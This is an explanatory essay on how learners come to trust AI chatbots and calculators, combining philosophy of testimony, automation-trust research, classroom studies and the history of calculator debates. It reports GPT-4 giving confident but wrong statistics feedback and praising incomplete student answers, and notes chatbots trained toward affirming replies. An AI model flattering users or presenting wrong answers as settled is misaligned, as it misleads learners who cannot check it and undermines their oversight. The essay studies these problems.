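# How novices come to defer to AI, and what the calculator debates predict

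## What does it mean to defer to a tool one cannot check?

To defer to a tool is to accept its answer without judging it independently. People do this with thermometers, maps and pocket calculators, and since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 they have done it with chatbots on nearly every subject that schools and universities teach. By then, teachers had spent decades arguing about what happens to learners who get answers from a machine before they can produce or judge those answers themselves. Philosophers, researchers in mathematics education and, more recently, experimenters who study how people work with AI have written about the problem. It is most serious for people still learning a subject, who have much to gain from a tool that answers questions but are poorly equipped to tell when it is wrong.

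In January 2024, 70 students in an introductory statistics course at the University of Munich took an online mock exam, and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote comments on their answers. One question gave a formula for predicting a household's spending on its summer holiday from its income and whether it had children. The children variable was 1 for a household with any children and 0 for a household with none, but in 30 comments GPT-4 mistook it for the number of children. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) reprints one of these comments in translation. It takes the student through the variables in order, enters 2 for children, and arrives at 945.36 euros.

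The comment is fluent but wrong. The sum as written comes to 878.64, not the 945.36 that the comment gives. The formula does give 945.36 with a 1 for children, so that figure is the right prediction for any household with children at that income. The platform had supplied GPT-4 with the lecturers' solutions, which probably explains how an incorrect derivation ended with a correct result. A student meeting yes/no variables for the first time had little to check the comment against, though one who already understood them would see the mistake at once.

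A language model such as GPT-4 is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, using patterns learned from a vast amount of writing. A chatbot is a language model trained further to answer people in conversation.

Herklotz and colleagues found errors in 167 of the 2,389 comments, or 7 percent, counting anything likely to confuse a beginner as an error. Some were easy to spot, as when GPT-4 rejected a correct answer in euros because the sample solution gave it in cents. The researchers worried more about plausible but wrong explanations of concepts. Of the surveyed students who had used the system, 93 percent rated the comments rather or very useful, but the survey did not show how many of the errors students had noticed. GPT-4 is an old model, so the 7 percent does not indicate how often a chatbot errs in 2026.

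A *novice* is a person who does not yet know enough of a subject to judge an answer in it on its merits. The same student may be a novice about regression but able to check a percentage. *Overreliance* is following a tool's answer when it is wrong. It is narrower than deference, since a student who copies a correct answer without checking it has deferred without being misled. *Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the tool is on the task. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people looking up information with a chatbot, participants with higher trust did worse on the questions where the chatbot was wrong and better on those where it was right.

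The *detection rate* is the share of a tool's errors that its user notices. Li, Song and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a statistics chatbot for *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* Learners had about a 15 percent chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a university's summary of the work. *Oversight* means checking a system's outputs and correcting or rejecting the wrong ones, so it depends on detection.

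### Four ways to check an answer

The most direct way to check a tool's answer is to redo the work. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), the chatbot gave one student a mean of 11. The student, who could work out an average, asked whether it wasn't 12.167, and the chatbot apologized and gave the right figure. Someone who cannot yet do the calculation can't check the answer this way, and anyone who redid every calculation would have little need for the tool.

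An easier check is computational estimation, finding a rough answer without working it out exactly. In the Munich comment, 0.28 times 2,700 is about 750; adding 260 gives roughly 1,010, and subtracting twice 67 leaves less than 880. So 945 cannot be the answer to the sum as written. Estimation draws on number sense, a working feel for the size of numbers and the effects of operations, which many people have without knowing any statistics. But a student who caught the arithmetic slip and missed the mistake about the variable would change 945 to 879, even though 945 was the only correct part of the calculation.

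A learner can also compare the answer with an independent source such as a textbook, a teacher or another program. Six other Munich comments from GPT-4 gave the impression that the Spearman correlation suits only numerical measurements. It also works for ordered categories, as a textbook would have shown. Novices can use this check only if they suspect that something needs looking up and can understand what they find. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a beginner faced with an error message and a chatbot reply that presented the error as fixed. The error message was an independent check on the chatbot, but the beginner could not understand it.

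The remaining option is to rely on the tool's track record on similar questions. The user then does not examine the current answer, so ignorance of the subject is less of a handicap.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a paper on conflicting expert testimony, similarly divides the options into trying to assess the issue oneself and assessing how reliable the people testifying are. Redoing and estimating are ways to assess the issue oneself, and they fail on exactly the points the novice has yet to learn. The novice is mostly left with judging the source, a problem philosophers had worked on well before chatbots existed.

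### Hardwig's case for believing what one cannot verify

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) noted that he believed many things without having the evidence for them, for instance that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one such belief, but not for all of them. He proposed that if person A has good reasons to believe a proposition *p*, and person B has good reasons to believe that A has them, then B also has good reasons to believe *p*, even without having A's reasons.

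B's reasons show that A knows the subject, but the case for *p* is no stronger after B learns of A's evidence than it was before. So the chain of appeals has to end with someone who has the evidence.

Hardwig then supposes that B has not carried out the inquiry, may never be able to, and cannot assess A's evidence or perhaps even understand it. He argues that B's belief can still be rational, because denying this would make a large share of the beliefs in any complex culture irrational, and that share would grow as the culture's knowledge grew. He adds that a person who insisted on intellectual independence everywhere would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who deferred, and concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself."

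Experts also rely on work they cannot check, even within their own fields. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, who measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of them would not have known how the group arrived at a given number in the paper.

He does set limits on deference. A layperson may refuse to defer on the grounds that the expert is biased or dishonest. A layperson who cannot find out who the experts are cannot defer rationally. When experts disagree, the layperson should suspend judgment or admit that the choice has no rational basis.

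With a small change, the argument extends to a calculator. A calculator has no reasons for its answers, but its designers know why its procedure gives correct products, so the chain ends with them. It is harder to say where the chain ends with a language model. Developers can report how often the model has answered similar questions correctly, but usually nobody has examined the grounds for the particular answer a student sees.

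Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks that some AI systems can still count as authorities, if authority depends on reliability and being in a better position to know. One view of how much weight their outputs should get, which he calls AI preemptionism, is that they replace the user's own reasons. The argument for this view is based on track records. If a tool answers 95 percent of yes/no questions correctly, a student answers 60 percent correctly, and their errors are independent, the tool is right in about 93 percent of the cases where they disagree. A student who splits the difference therefore loses accuracy.

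Lange rejects preemptionism, partly because AI systems lack the signs, such as hesitation, that show people when a human expert is out of their depth. He prefers a "total evidence" view, on which the output counts as one weighty reason alongside the user's own. The choice between these views matters a good deal for a doctor reading a scan with an AI system's help, but hardly at all for a novice, who has no reasons of her own for the output to replace or join.

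### Goldman's evidence, and how much of it carries over

Hardwig came to describe a layperson's trust in experts as blind. The philosopher Alvin Goldman thought this too pessimistic. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how someone who remains a novice could have grounds for trusting one of two disagreeing experts over the other. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give
- agreement from other experts
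- appraisals by people who judge experts, including credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- track records

Goldman's novice has two advantages over a student with a chatbot. He hears two experts contradict each other, so he knows that at least one is mistaken, whereas the student usually gets a single answer. He also knows that he is a novice, which the student may not. Some participants in Li and colleagues' experiment felt no need to check the chatbot's answer because they saw no conflict with what they already knew. But someone whose prior knowledge is thin or mistaken may see no conflict even when the answer is wrong.

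Many of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice can still watch experts debate, and may reasonably favour one who answers every objection over one who does not. Goldman also mentions quickness and smoothness, but warns that coached witnesses have both. A calculator offers no argument, whereas a chatbot offers one every time, but the chatbot's smoothness is close to worthless as a sign of reliability. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* that most public chatbots give confident and eloquent answers by default, even when the content is false.

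**Agreement.** Numbers count only so far as the sources are independent, and Goldman shows this with probabilities. Let X and Y both assert a claim H. Y's agreement adds evidence only if

P(Y asserts H, given that X does and H is true) > P(Y asserts H, given that X does and H is false).

If source Y repeats whatever source X asserts, Y will agree with X whether or not the claim H is true, so its agreement adds no evidence. Suppose X asserts H 90 percent of the time when H is true and 30 percent of the time when it is false. X's assertion then multiplies the odds of H by three. If an equally reliable and fully independent source also asserts H, the multiplier rises to nine, but agreement from a copy of X leaves it at three. Asking the same chatbot twice is closer to consulting a copy, and two chatbots trained on much the same text may share a mistake, so a textbook is a better second source.

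**Appraisals** carry over well from calculators to AI. Exam boards and teachers approve calculators, and AI developers and outside testers publish scores for AI systems. A teacher's endorsement can also lead students to trust a tool more than they should. Herklotz and colleagues suspect that students are not used to considering that information they receive in a classroom might be wrong.

To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors did. No one profits from a calculator giving one answer rather than another. Chatbots are more open to such bias, because people tend to prefer affirming replies and developers train models on people's preferences. Of the Munich comments that the researchers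 coded in detail, 68 percent contained praise or some other personal remark, and the praise sometimes went to students whose answers were incomplete.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can sometimes tell which past answers were right, because a claim that only specialists can judge at one time may be open to everyone later. Only a specialist can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a person who cannot repair an air conditioner can tell whether a repair has worked.

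A good track record is nearly ideal evidence for trusting a calculator, because it uses the same procedure on unknown sums as on the hundreds of known ones a pupil has seen it get right. A chatbot's good record on essay outlines is weak evidence about its answers on regression, and a novice may not discover that an explanation was wrong until an exam, if then. The record a novice remembers also leaves out most of the errors, because the novice didn't notice them. The Munich error rate and the detection rate from the experiment by Li and colleagues can be combined to illustrate this, though the systems differed. A tool that errs in 7 percent of its answers, used by someone who notices 15 percent of the errors, will appear to err about 1 percent of the time.

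Lange says users should withhold or revisit deference in four situations: the question lies outside the system's validated domain, the system shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons the system plausibly did not consider. A novice can act on a disagreement if she happens to look for a second opinion. Recognizing the other three situations requires knowledge of the subject, or of published tests, that she usually lacks.

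### Why calculators are the best-documented precedent

Microsoft (2025) acknowledged in a report on generative AI and learning outcomes that there were no long-term data and few studies in schools. But there are about fifty years of evidence on calculators, which also give learners finished answers, often before they could have produced those answers themselves. Researchers compared classes that used calculators with classes that did not, and some programmed calculators to show wrong answers to see who would notice.

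The comparisons usually report an *effect size*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. If one class averages 54 on a test, another averages 50 and the standard deviation is 8, the effect size is 0.5. Most of these studies tested whether pupils kept their skill at arithmetic. Far fewer tested whether pupils noticed when the machine's answer was wrong, which is a different ability and the one people need for oversight. Calculators are also an imperfect analogy for AI, chiefly because a working calculator almost never errs unless somebody presses the wrong key.

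*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who stayed engaged with the reasoning. But deference is not a mistake in itself. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) allows that a technology can be a legitimate authority for a task when people understand well enough what it can and cannot do. A pupil who takes 347 × 86 = 29,842 from a calculator meets that condition without checking the answer. The Munich student could have met it too if she had known how often GPT-4 went wrong on questions like hers.

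## How does trust in such a tool form?

Students seldom know how often a tool gets questions like theirs wrong, but they still come to trust or distrust it. Long before chatbots existed, engineers and psychologists were studying how people come to trust automation, meaning technology that selects information, makes decisions or controls a process. They mostly studied pilots, drivers and people running industrial plants. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she could lose something.

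Trust is different from reliance, which is what a person actually does with a tool. Beliefs about the tool shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use it, and practical matters such as time pressure determine whether the person acts on that intention. A student who copies a chatbot's answer ten minutes before a deadline has deferred to it, but may not trust it much.

Later researchers often divide trust into three layers: each person's general tendency to trust machines, the influence of the situation, and what the person has learned about the particular tool, some of it before using it.

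### Before the first answer

According to Lee and See, trust in a machine can rest on its performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works) or its purpose (what its designers built it for). In experiments, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with a high level of faith in it and developed a sense of its dependability and predictability afterwards. This reversed the order proposed by an early theory, which held that trust in machines, like trust between couples, starts with performance and only later becomes something like faith. Lee and See conclude that there are no fixed stages, and that people build trust from whatever information they have.

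A novice opening a chatbot for the first time knows little about it except its purpose. It accepts questions on any subject, so it is presumably meant to answer them. Its process is hidden, and she can judge its performance only as far as she can tell right answers from wrong ones. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe definitions of trust in automation in which the first stage is a mental model of the system accurate enough to predict its behaviour. By such a definition, hardly anyone trusts a chatbot and few schoolchildren trust a calculator, which suggests that the definition fits trained operators better than learners.

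A tool's reputation also shapes trust before people use it, and can offset what they later experience. People respond more slowly to a warning signal after it has given false alarms. In an experiment that Lee and See cite, gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect. People also trust whole categories. They trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the job, and they probably extend similar trust to a tool that a school hands out.

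### First experiences and the errors people notice

Early experience has a lasting effect on trust. People who first met an unreliable system trusted and used it less even after it had improved, and trust held up better when reliability started high and then fell than when it started low and rose. Lee and See suggest this happens because people don't use a system they distrust, so they get little chance to see it do well and regain trust in it. But people who start out expecting perfection may abandon a tool once they find that it is imperfect.

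A fault lowers trust most right away, and the rest of its effect follows over time along a roughly exponential curve. A model that included this delayed effect accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variation in how much operators relied on an automatic controller. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant one, which operators could learn to work around. Trust also tended to follow a system's worst behaviour, so a noticed error probably lowers trust more than a correct answer raises it.

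An error that nobody notices does not reduce users' trust in a tool. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the ship drifted off course for 24 hours without the crew intervening, and then ran aground. For most of that day, the system seemed as reliable to the crew as it did when it was working.

In one study, researchers gave drivers a navigation aid that made mistakes. Trust and reliance fell further among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Lee and See attribute this to drivers' greater self-confidence in the familiar city. Drivers who knew the streets could presumably also tell more easily when a route was bad. A student learning regression is in the same position as a driver in the unfamiliar city.

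### Why people who check badly trust more

Suppose a tool errs on a share *e* of its answers, and its user notices a share *d* of those errors, her detection rate. If she takes every answer she doesn't catch as correct, then

apparent reliability = 1 − *e* × *d*.

If a tool is wrong 20 percent of the time, a user who notices 15 percent of its errors, about the rate among learners with a faulty statistics chatbot, sees it fail on 3 percent of questions. A user who notices 60 percent sees it fail on 12 percent. If the errors are independent of one another, the chance of noticing none in the first ten answers is the share of answers that seem correct raised to the tenth power, which is about 74 percent for the first user and 28 percent for the second.

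| Share of errors noticed | Apparent reliability | Chance of noticing no error in ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 97% | 74% |
| 60% | 88% | 28% |
| 100% | 80% | 11% |

About three in four of the poorest checkers would therefore notice nothing wrong in their first ten answers, even though ten answers contain two errors on average. Because first impressions count so much, the last column may matter more than the middle one. Lee and See also report signs that trust drops sharply once reliability falls below some level, which different studies put at 90, 70 or 60 percent depending on the system. The tool appears 97 percent reliable to the poorest checkers, which is above all three levels, but only 88 percent reliable to the better checkers, which is below the highest.

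A user cannot work out a tool's true error rate from the errors she notices. If the tool errs on 5 percent of questions and she notices 60 percent of those errors, it appears to fail on 3 percent of questions. A tool that errs on 3 percent of questions would look the same to someone who notices every error. To tell the two cases apart, she would need to know what share of errors she notices, and she can't count the ones she misses.

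The formula assumes that nobody else points out errors. Suppose a teacher or an exam later reveals half of the errors that the poor checker missed. She then learns of 57.5 percent of all the tool's errors, and its apparent reliability falls to 88.5 percent, close to what the better checker sees without help. Her estimate falls only if she traces the lost marks back to the tool and doesn't blame her own memory or understanding.

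It also assumes that the user never rejects a correct answer. If the poor checker also rejects 5 percent of the correct answers, the tool appears 93 percent reliable to her. She would have to reject about 21 percent of them for the tool to appear 80 percent reliable, which is its true reliability. Her trust would then match the tool's overall record, but only 15 percent of the answers she rejected would be wrong. A user's trust can therefore be calibrated to a tool's overall reliability even if she has no skill at telling which answers to reject.

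Detection rates also differ by kind of mistake. Suppose that out of 100 answers, ten contain arithmetic slips and ten contain conceptual mistakes. A student who notices three of the slips and none of the conceptual mistakes has the same 15 percent detection rate as before. She will think the tool makes a few arithmetic slips but no conceptual mistakes, so she will rely on it most for concepts, where she most needs to check it. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that varies with what each part of a system can do. In the experiments they review, a fault in one controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. But those operators could see which controller had failed, whereas a chatbot answers every kind of question in the same window and the same tone.

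People who trust automation more are not necessarily worse at catching its failures. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, which Lee and See discuss, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures in one condition, against 18.7 percent for low scorers. Inexperienced people are not always more trusting, either. In another study, students who were not used to automation had more confidence in themselves than pilots who were, tended to distrust the automation, and handed fewer tasks to it. The formula covers only the evidence that one user gathers about one tool. In that evidence, a low detection rate always makes the tool look more reliable than it is, unless false alarms or outside feedback offset the effect.

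### Cues that stand in for checking

People judge a tool by how it presents its answers as well as by how many errors they notice. Users can do this even when they can't judge the content, and a chatbot's presentation gives them far more to go on than a calculator's.

Language is the strongest of these cues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) argues that people are used to hearing coherent speech only from other people, whose words express what they believe and understand. It calls the impression of a mind behind fluent text *linguistic pareidolia*, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. According to the paper, knowing that the text comes from a computer may not dispel this impression. People read understanding into ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, but the paper cites two philosophers, Cappelen and Dever, who think the impression soon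 wore off. With current chatbots it can last through a long conversation, even though accuracy can decline as the conversation goes on.

This argument about how people interpret chatbots doesn't measure how often they accept a wrong answer as a result. Older experiments give mixed evidence on whether a more human manner would raise reliance. In one, people were more likely to reject help from an automated aid than from a human one, even when they said they preferred the automated aid, which is a reason to expect that it would. In another, participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some handed it to an automatic controller, and others handed it to the same controller believing it was another operator. Trust dropped quickly in both groups when performance declined. Believing the controller was human did not preserve trust when people could see it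 failing, but a novice sees few of a chatbot's failures.

A confident tone has a less consistent effect. Lee and See describe research in which computers that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant users, while more submissive users preferred a tentative suggestion. Liking a tool's manner may make people more willing to keep using it, but it doesn't necessarily mean they believe its answers. Speed is an even poorer guide to whether an answer is right, since a calculator responds just as fast when somebody has pressed the wrong key, and a chatbot can produce a wrong explanation as quickly as a right one.

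Children may be especially open to cues of this kind. Freire and colleagues mention research in which children talked about clouds as if they had intentions, and note that children readily credit animals with beliefs and desires. But a child can treat a talking device as if it had a mind and still doubt it, so we can't tell from this tendency whether the child will keep believing the device after it has been wrong.

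A teacher's endorsement differs from these other cues because the teacher may have real grounds for it. What the teacher says about checking also matters. Researchers have seen students treat graphing calculators, which draw curves as well as doing sums, as "black boxes" and accept their output blindly. Doerr and Zangor did not find this in the one class they studied closely in 2000, where the teacher stressed using one's own mathematical reasoning to question the calculator's results. One class is little evidence, but it suggests that a teacher can recommend a tool without teaching students to accept whatever it produces.

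### How trust becomes a habit

People tend to check a tool less as they come to trust it more. Lee and See point out that trust may then keep growing even if faults occur now and then. This makes *d* in the formula depend on trust. A person who can catch 60 percent of a tool's errors when she looks, but who looks at only a quarter of the answers, notices 15 percent of the errors overall. If she counts the unexamined answers as correct, she overestimates the tool's accuracy as much as the novice does. She can correct for this by remembering how few answers she examined, but that correction won't help a novice who has looked carefully at every one.

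Experiments on monitoring are consistent with this account. People who only had to watch an automated system detected almost all of its failures, but people who also had other tasks and were using a highly reliable system detected far fewer. Researchers found the same result with experienced pilots and with rare faults. In one flight simulation, handing the monitoring back to participants for ten minutes substantially improved how well they detected failures afterwards.

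Checking less can also be sensible. Checking takes time, and someone who weighs that time against the chance of a failure will let some errors through. To weigh them well, a person needs to know roughly how likely a failure is, and a novice has to estimate that from the distorted record.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen treats this late stage as a kind of trust. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, he argues that to trust something in this sense is to rely on it while putting the question of its reliability out of mind. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground at every step but tests it first, so he doesn't trust it. On a pavement, he trusts the ground and walks along thinking about something else. Most philosophers have held that we can trust only people or groups of people, because trust involves expecting goodwill or commitment, and that we merely rely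 on objects. Nguyen replies that climbers talk of trusting a rope, and that people feel something like betrayal when solid ground gives way.

Trust in Nguyen's sense is a lasting disposition that can be stronger or weaker, and a surprise can interrupt it without destroying it. A student trusts a chatbot in this sense once she has stopped wondering whether to defer to it, so deferring once after wondering is not yet trust.

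Nguyen does not regard this as a failing. A long chain of reasoning will not fit into a person's attention all at once, so she has to use her earlier conclusions without going through the reasons again. She takes those conclusions directly from memory, and when she trusts an outside source, she relies on it just as directly. Nguyen's example is a shopping list that he and his spouse keep in a shared online document. In the shop he buys what is on the list without asking who entered each item or whether either of them made a mistake.

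The same open line lets errors spread, because each part of the system takes what it receives and passes it on. The student questioned ChatGPT's answer when it gave her a mean of 11 instead of 12.167. If she had used the 11 to calculate a standard deviation, and then used that in a significance test, every later figure would have been wrong, however carefully she did the later steps. Nguyen sees gullibility as opening such a line too readily, and he thinks the efficiency and the vulnerability are inseparable because both come from removing checks.

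This account is in tension with Lee and See's. In theirs, trust responds to evidence, though slowly, and designers can improve it by giving people better information. A person with Nguyen's unquestioning attitude is no longer looking for that evidence. In the formula, *d* has fallen towards zero, and at zero any tool appears perfectly reliable, whatever its error rate. She can still notice a very large failure or be warned by someone else. But information on a screen may not help her much if she has stopped asking the question it answers.

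### Master, servant, partner, extension of self

Researchers in mathematics education saw several of these attitudes in classrooms. In *Reshaping Teacher and Student Roles in Technology-Enriched Classrooms*, Goos, Renshaw and colleagues (2000) followed five senior secondary classes in an Australian city, visiting at least once a week, and described four relationships between students and technology.

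Technology is the *master* when students depend on it because they know only a few of its operations or because they lack the mathematics. Students who lack the mathematics are reduced to "blind consumption of whatever output is generated". As a *servant*, the calculator replaces tedious work. Students treat its output as authoritative, though a discerning student still watches for unreasonable results in case of a keying error. When the calculator is a *partner*, students use it to explore, and they judge its output against mathematics they know. At the highest level, the *extension of self*, the calculator is as much a part of a student's resources as her own know-how.

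That last description sounds much like Nguyen's trust, but his account leaves open whether the user could recognize an odd result. A student for whom the tool is master and a student at the highest level may both use a result without stopping to question it, though only the student at the highest level knows enough mathematics to notice when it looks odd.

In one lesson, a student called Nerida used her calculator for a problem about an economy with four sectors. She had worked out that the answer must have four rows and one column, but the calculator returned an error message about dimensions. Comparing screens with two classmates helped her eventually see that she had typed the number 200 three times instead of four. If she had typed four numbers but got one wrong, the calculator would not have returned an error message. In another lesson, the whole class disputed the output of a student's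 program, and classmates found wrong signs in two places in its formula.

Both lessons took place in the class of a teacher who was already an expert with the technology. Goos and colleagues did not count how many students had each relationship with the technology, and their classroom examples of students illustrate the partner and the extension of self, but not the master. The four roles are useful descriptions, but they cannot show how common blind acceptance was.

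McCulloch, Kenney and Keene's *What to Trust* (2013) does give a count, but of what students said they would do. They surveyed all 111 students taking Advanced Placement calculus, a university-level course, at four high schools in the northeastern United States. The schools had lent every student a graphing calculator, and the course exam allowed its use. The survey asked students to imagine solving a problem on their own, checking it with the calculator and getting a different answer. It then asked which answer they would trust and why.

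Sixty students (54 percent) chose the calculator's answer, 39 chose their own and 12 chose neither. Of the 60, 36 mentioned careless errors in work by hand, while many of those who trusted themselves mentioned pressing the wrong key. Thirteen of the 60 said that calculators don't make mistakes. Five cited their own weakness in mathematics ("It is better at algebra than me"), although their teachers rated three of them among the strong students. Six students trusted their own answer because they were confident in their ability, but teachers placed none of them in the top group. Across the whole sample, the choice was not significantly associated with teacher-rated ability, gender, the student's teacher or comfort with the calculator.

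The figures do not quite support McCulloch and her co-authors' worry that more than half of these able students were giving authority to the tool over themselves. The survey question left open which answer was right, and a slip on paper is a likelier cause of a mismatch than a fault in the machine, so choosing the calculator is often reasonable. Sixteen of the 60 said they would first check both their written work and what they had entered. The student who wrote "I'd try to change my work to match the calculator answer" showed clearer deference, because that plan could turn a correct solution into a wrong one if the student had made a keying error. At the other extreme, *Deciding What to Trust*, an earlier paper on the same survey, quotes a student who would trust neither answer until they found the mistake.

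McCulloch and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the survey didn't specify whether the imagined problem was homework or part of an exam, where students might have no time to look again. The students in the imagined situation also already had their own answer and knew that it differed from the calculator's, whereas experiments with rigged calculators test whether people notice a wrong answer at all. A novice who asks a chatbot something she cannot work out herself has no answer of her own to compare with the chatbot's.

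## What did each side of the calculator dispute predict, and what did schools do?

A student who has worked out an answer can at least notice when a calculator gives a different one. Much of the dispute over calculators in schools was about whether pupils should learn to work out answers themselves before they got calculators. The dispute began when calculators became cheap. They cost hundreds of dollars in the early 1970s, but some models sold for $8 by 1976, as the historian Bronwen Everill recounts in *Once It Was Pocket Calculators Altering the Teaching of Math* (2025). An administrator in the Princeton school district said that year that the danger was schools failing to deal with the question, "because the kid has them anyway."

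### What the two camps expected

In October 1974, the journal *The Mathematics Teacher* published a poll of teachers, mathematicians and laypeople, which the Mathematics Council of the Alberta Teachers' Association reprinted in *Calculators in the Classroom* (1977). Seventy-two percent opposed giving every seventh-grader a calculator to use throughout secondary school. Some worried about the cost, and others worried that the calculator would become a crutch or that students' minds "would get lazy." Yet 96 percent agreed that calculators would allow more realistic problems and so increase motivation. If the same people answered both questions, at least 68 percent expected this benefit and still opposed the proposal.

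Another question in the poll referred to "declining arithmetic computation test scores" at a time when few pupils owned a calculator. Critics who later blamed calculators for weak arithmetic therefore needed more evidence than falling scores.

Critics predicted that pupils would lose their skill at written arithmetic, become helpless without a calculator and understand less mathematics. John Saxon, an Oklahoma publisher of back-to-basics textbooks, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators* that some young children would see the calculator as "a magic box" and then resist the "dog work" that gives people the number sense to use it intelligently. He accepted calculators in high school, and perhaps in junior high.

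Reformers expected calculators to free up time. David Pagni, an education professor in California, told the same newspaper that a class might spend six weeks of a year on one operation, and that cutting back on long division could free four weeks for logic, reasoning or statistics. Reformers also expected pupils to like mathematics more and to tackle problems whose arithmetic would otherwise have been too hard for them.

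Countryman and Wilson (1991), in *Living in a Mathematical World*, called the calculator "a tool, rather than a crutch." In their example, a school has to transport 391 pupils in buses with 29 seats. By hand, the division takes at least eight steps, and a pupil who completes them all may still answer 13.48 buses. A calculator also shows 13.48, but it leaves the class more time to discuss why the school needs 14.

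People on both sides had a financial interest. Saxon sold the kind of textbook he recommended, and Rockwell International, which made calculators, sponsored a symposium for Chicago teachers in December 1974. The speakers were more cautious than salespeople would have been. Max Bell of the University of Chicago hoped that calculators would not cause "the rotting of the student's mind" or the loss of ordinary calculation, but said it would probably take more research to show this.

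Both camps cared about noticing wrong answers. A Scottish committee on school mathematics wrote in 1977 that errors made with calculating aids tend to produce wildly wrong answers, and that pupils were unwilling to make even rudimentary checks. It argued that a numerate person knows before touching the keys that 19.35 × 21.77 is not far from 400. George Immerzeel, who had taught with calculators for over ten years, told the Chicago teachers that people without basic computational reflexes were crippled because they could not estimate.

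The two camps disagreed about how children acquire this ability. Saxon thought it came from years of drill. Anthony Ralston, a retired professor of computer science and mathematics, wanted schools to stop teaching written arithmetic. In *Groping and Hoping for a Consensus on Calculator Use* (1999), a debate issue from the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM), he argued that mental arithmetic and free use of calculators would develop number sense better. Tests of written arithmetic cannot settle this disagreement, because they do not measure number sense.

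### Opinion before the first big decision

In 1979, the Priorities in School Mathematics project surveyed educators, parents and school board members. *Using Calculators in Pre-College Education* (Suydam, 1981) reported the share of each group that agreed with various uses of calculators, and the share that wanted pupils to learn written methods first.

| Statement about calculators | Professionals | Lay people |
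|---|---|---|
| Use them for checking answers | 93% | 89% |
| Use them for word problems | 70% | 38% |
| Use them for homework | 66% | 37% |
| Use them for developing ideas and concepts | 59% | 49% |
| Use them in tests | 50% | 22% |
| Postpone them until pupils have learned written methods | 67% | 88% |

The most popular use was checking answers. A child who spends years checking her answers against a calculator gets little practice at judging the calculator's answers, which is what oversight requires, and may learn to defer to it when their answers differ. The survey did not test this, and neither side seems to have given it much attention.

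A Chicago teacher at the 1974 symposium said that children aged seven to ten had first tested the calculator on sums they already knew, such as 2 + 2. They began to trust it when it gave the right answers, then moved on to multiplications too large for them to verify.

### From the 1980 endorsement to the 1989 standards

NCTM's *Agenda for Action* (1980) called on schools to "take full advantage" of calculators and computers in every grade. It also said that a significant part of early teaching must develop number concepts and skills without calculators, and that calculators should become readily available once long computations took more effort than their educational value justified. The *Agenda* thus already recommended a mild form of basics first, though many later critics of the council remembered only its endorsement of the technology.

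NCTM said it had seriously considered the 1979 opinion survey, but noted that recommendations don't follow from surveys alone. It argued for calculators mainly because their spread through society had changed the skills citizens needed. There was also supporting research, which Suydam complained many people ignored. She found that pupils who used calculators in lessons generally scored at least as high as others, even on tests taken without calculators. About two-thirds of the studies she covered dealt with achievement.

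Teachers were slower to act than the council. In a Missouri survey of 194 teachers that Suydam describes, 84 percent said calculators should be available to children in school, but only 35 percent had used them in mathematics classes. Eighty percent thought children should master the four operations first, including 89 percent of senior high school teachers and 76 percent of primary teachers.

At its annual meeting in April 1986, the council refined its policy to recommend calculators at all levels of school mathematics. It said teachers should spend the time saved on understanding, reasoning and applications. Outside the hotel, Saxon led a small group of protesting teachers, one of whose signs read "The Button's Nothin' Till the Brain's Trained" (Rothman, 1986, in *Math*). Reformers had some research to answer the charge that calculators made students dependent, but it was limited. *Lets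 Bring Calculators Out of the Closet* (1986) quotes a finding of "no evidence" that students in one problem-solving study had become dependent.

Two years later, the council asked the heads of the state school systems to endorse its policy. Their debate on it was the longest of their 1988 meeting, according to *Using Calculators in Math Courses Doesn't Add Up, Some Chiefs Say* (Mathis, 1988). West Virginia's superintendent suggested that pupils needed to master basic computation first, while Minnesota's representative appealed to the judgment of mathematics experts and teachers. In Mathis's account, neither argument drew on experiments. The state heads settled on a statement that backed the policy but added that calculators "should not diminish the importance of gaining computational skills."

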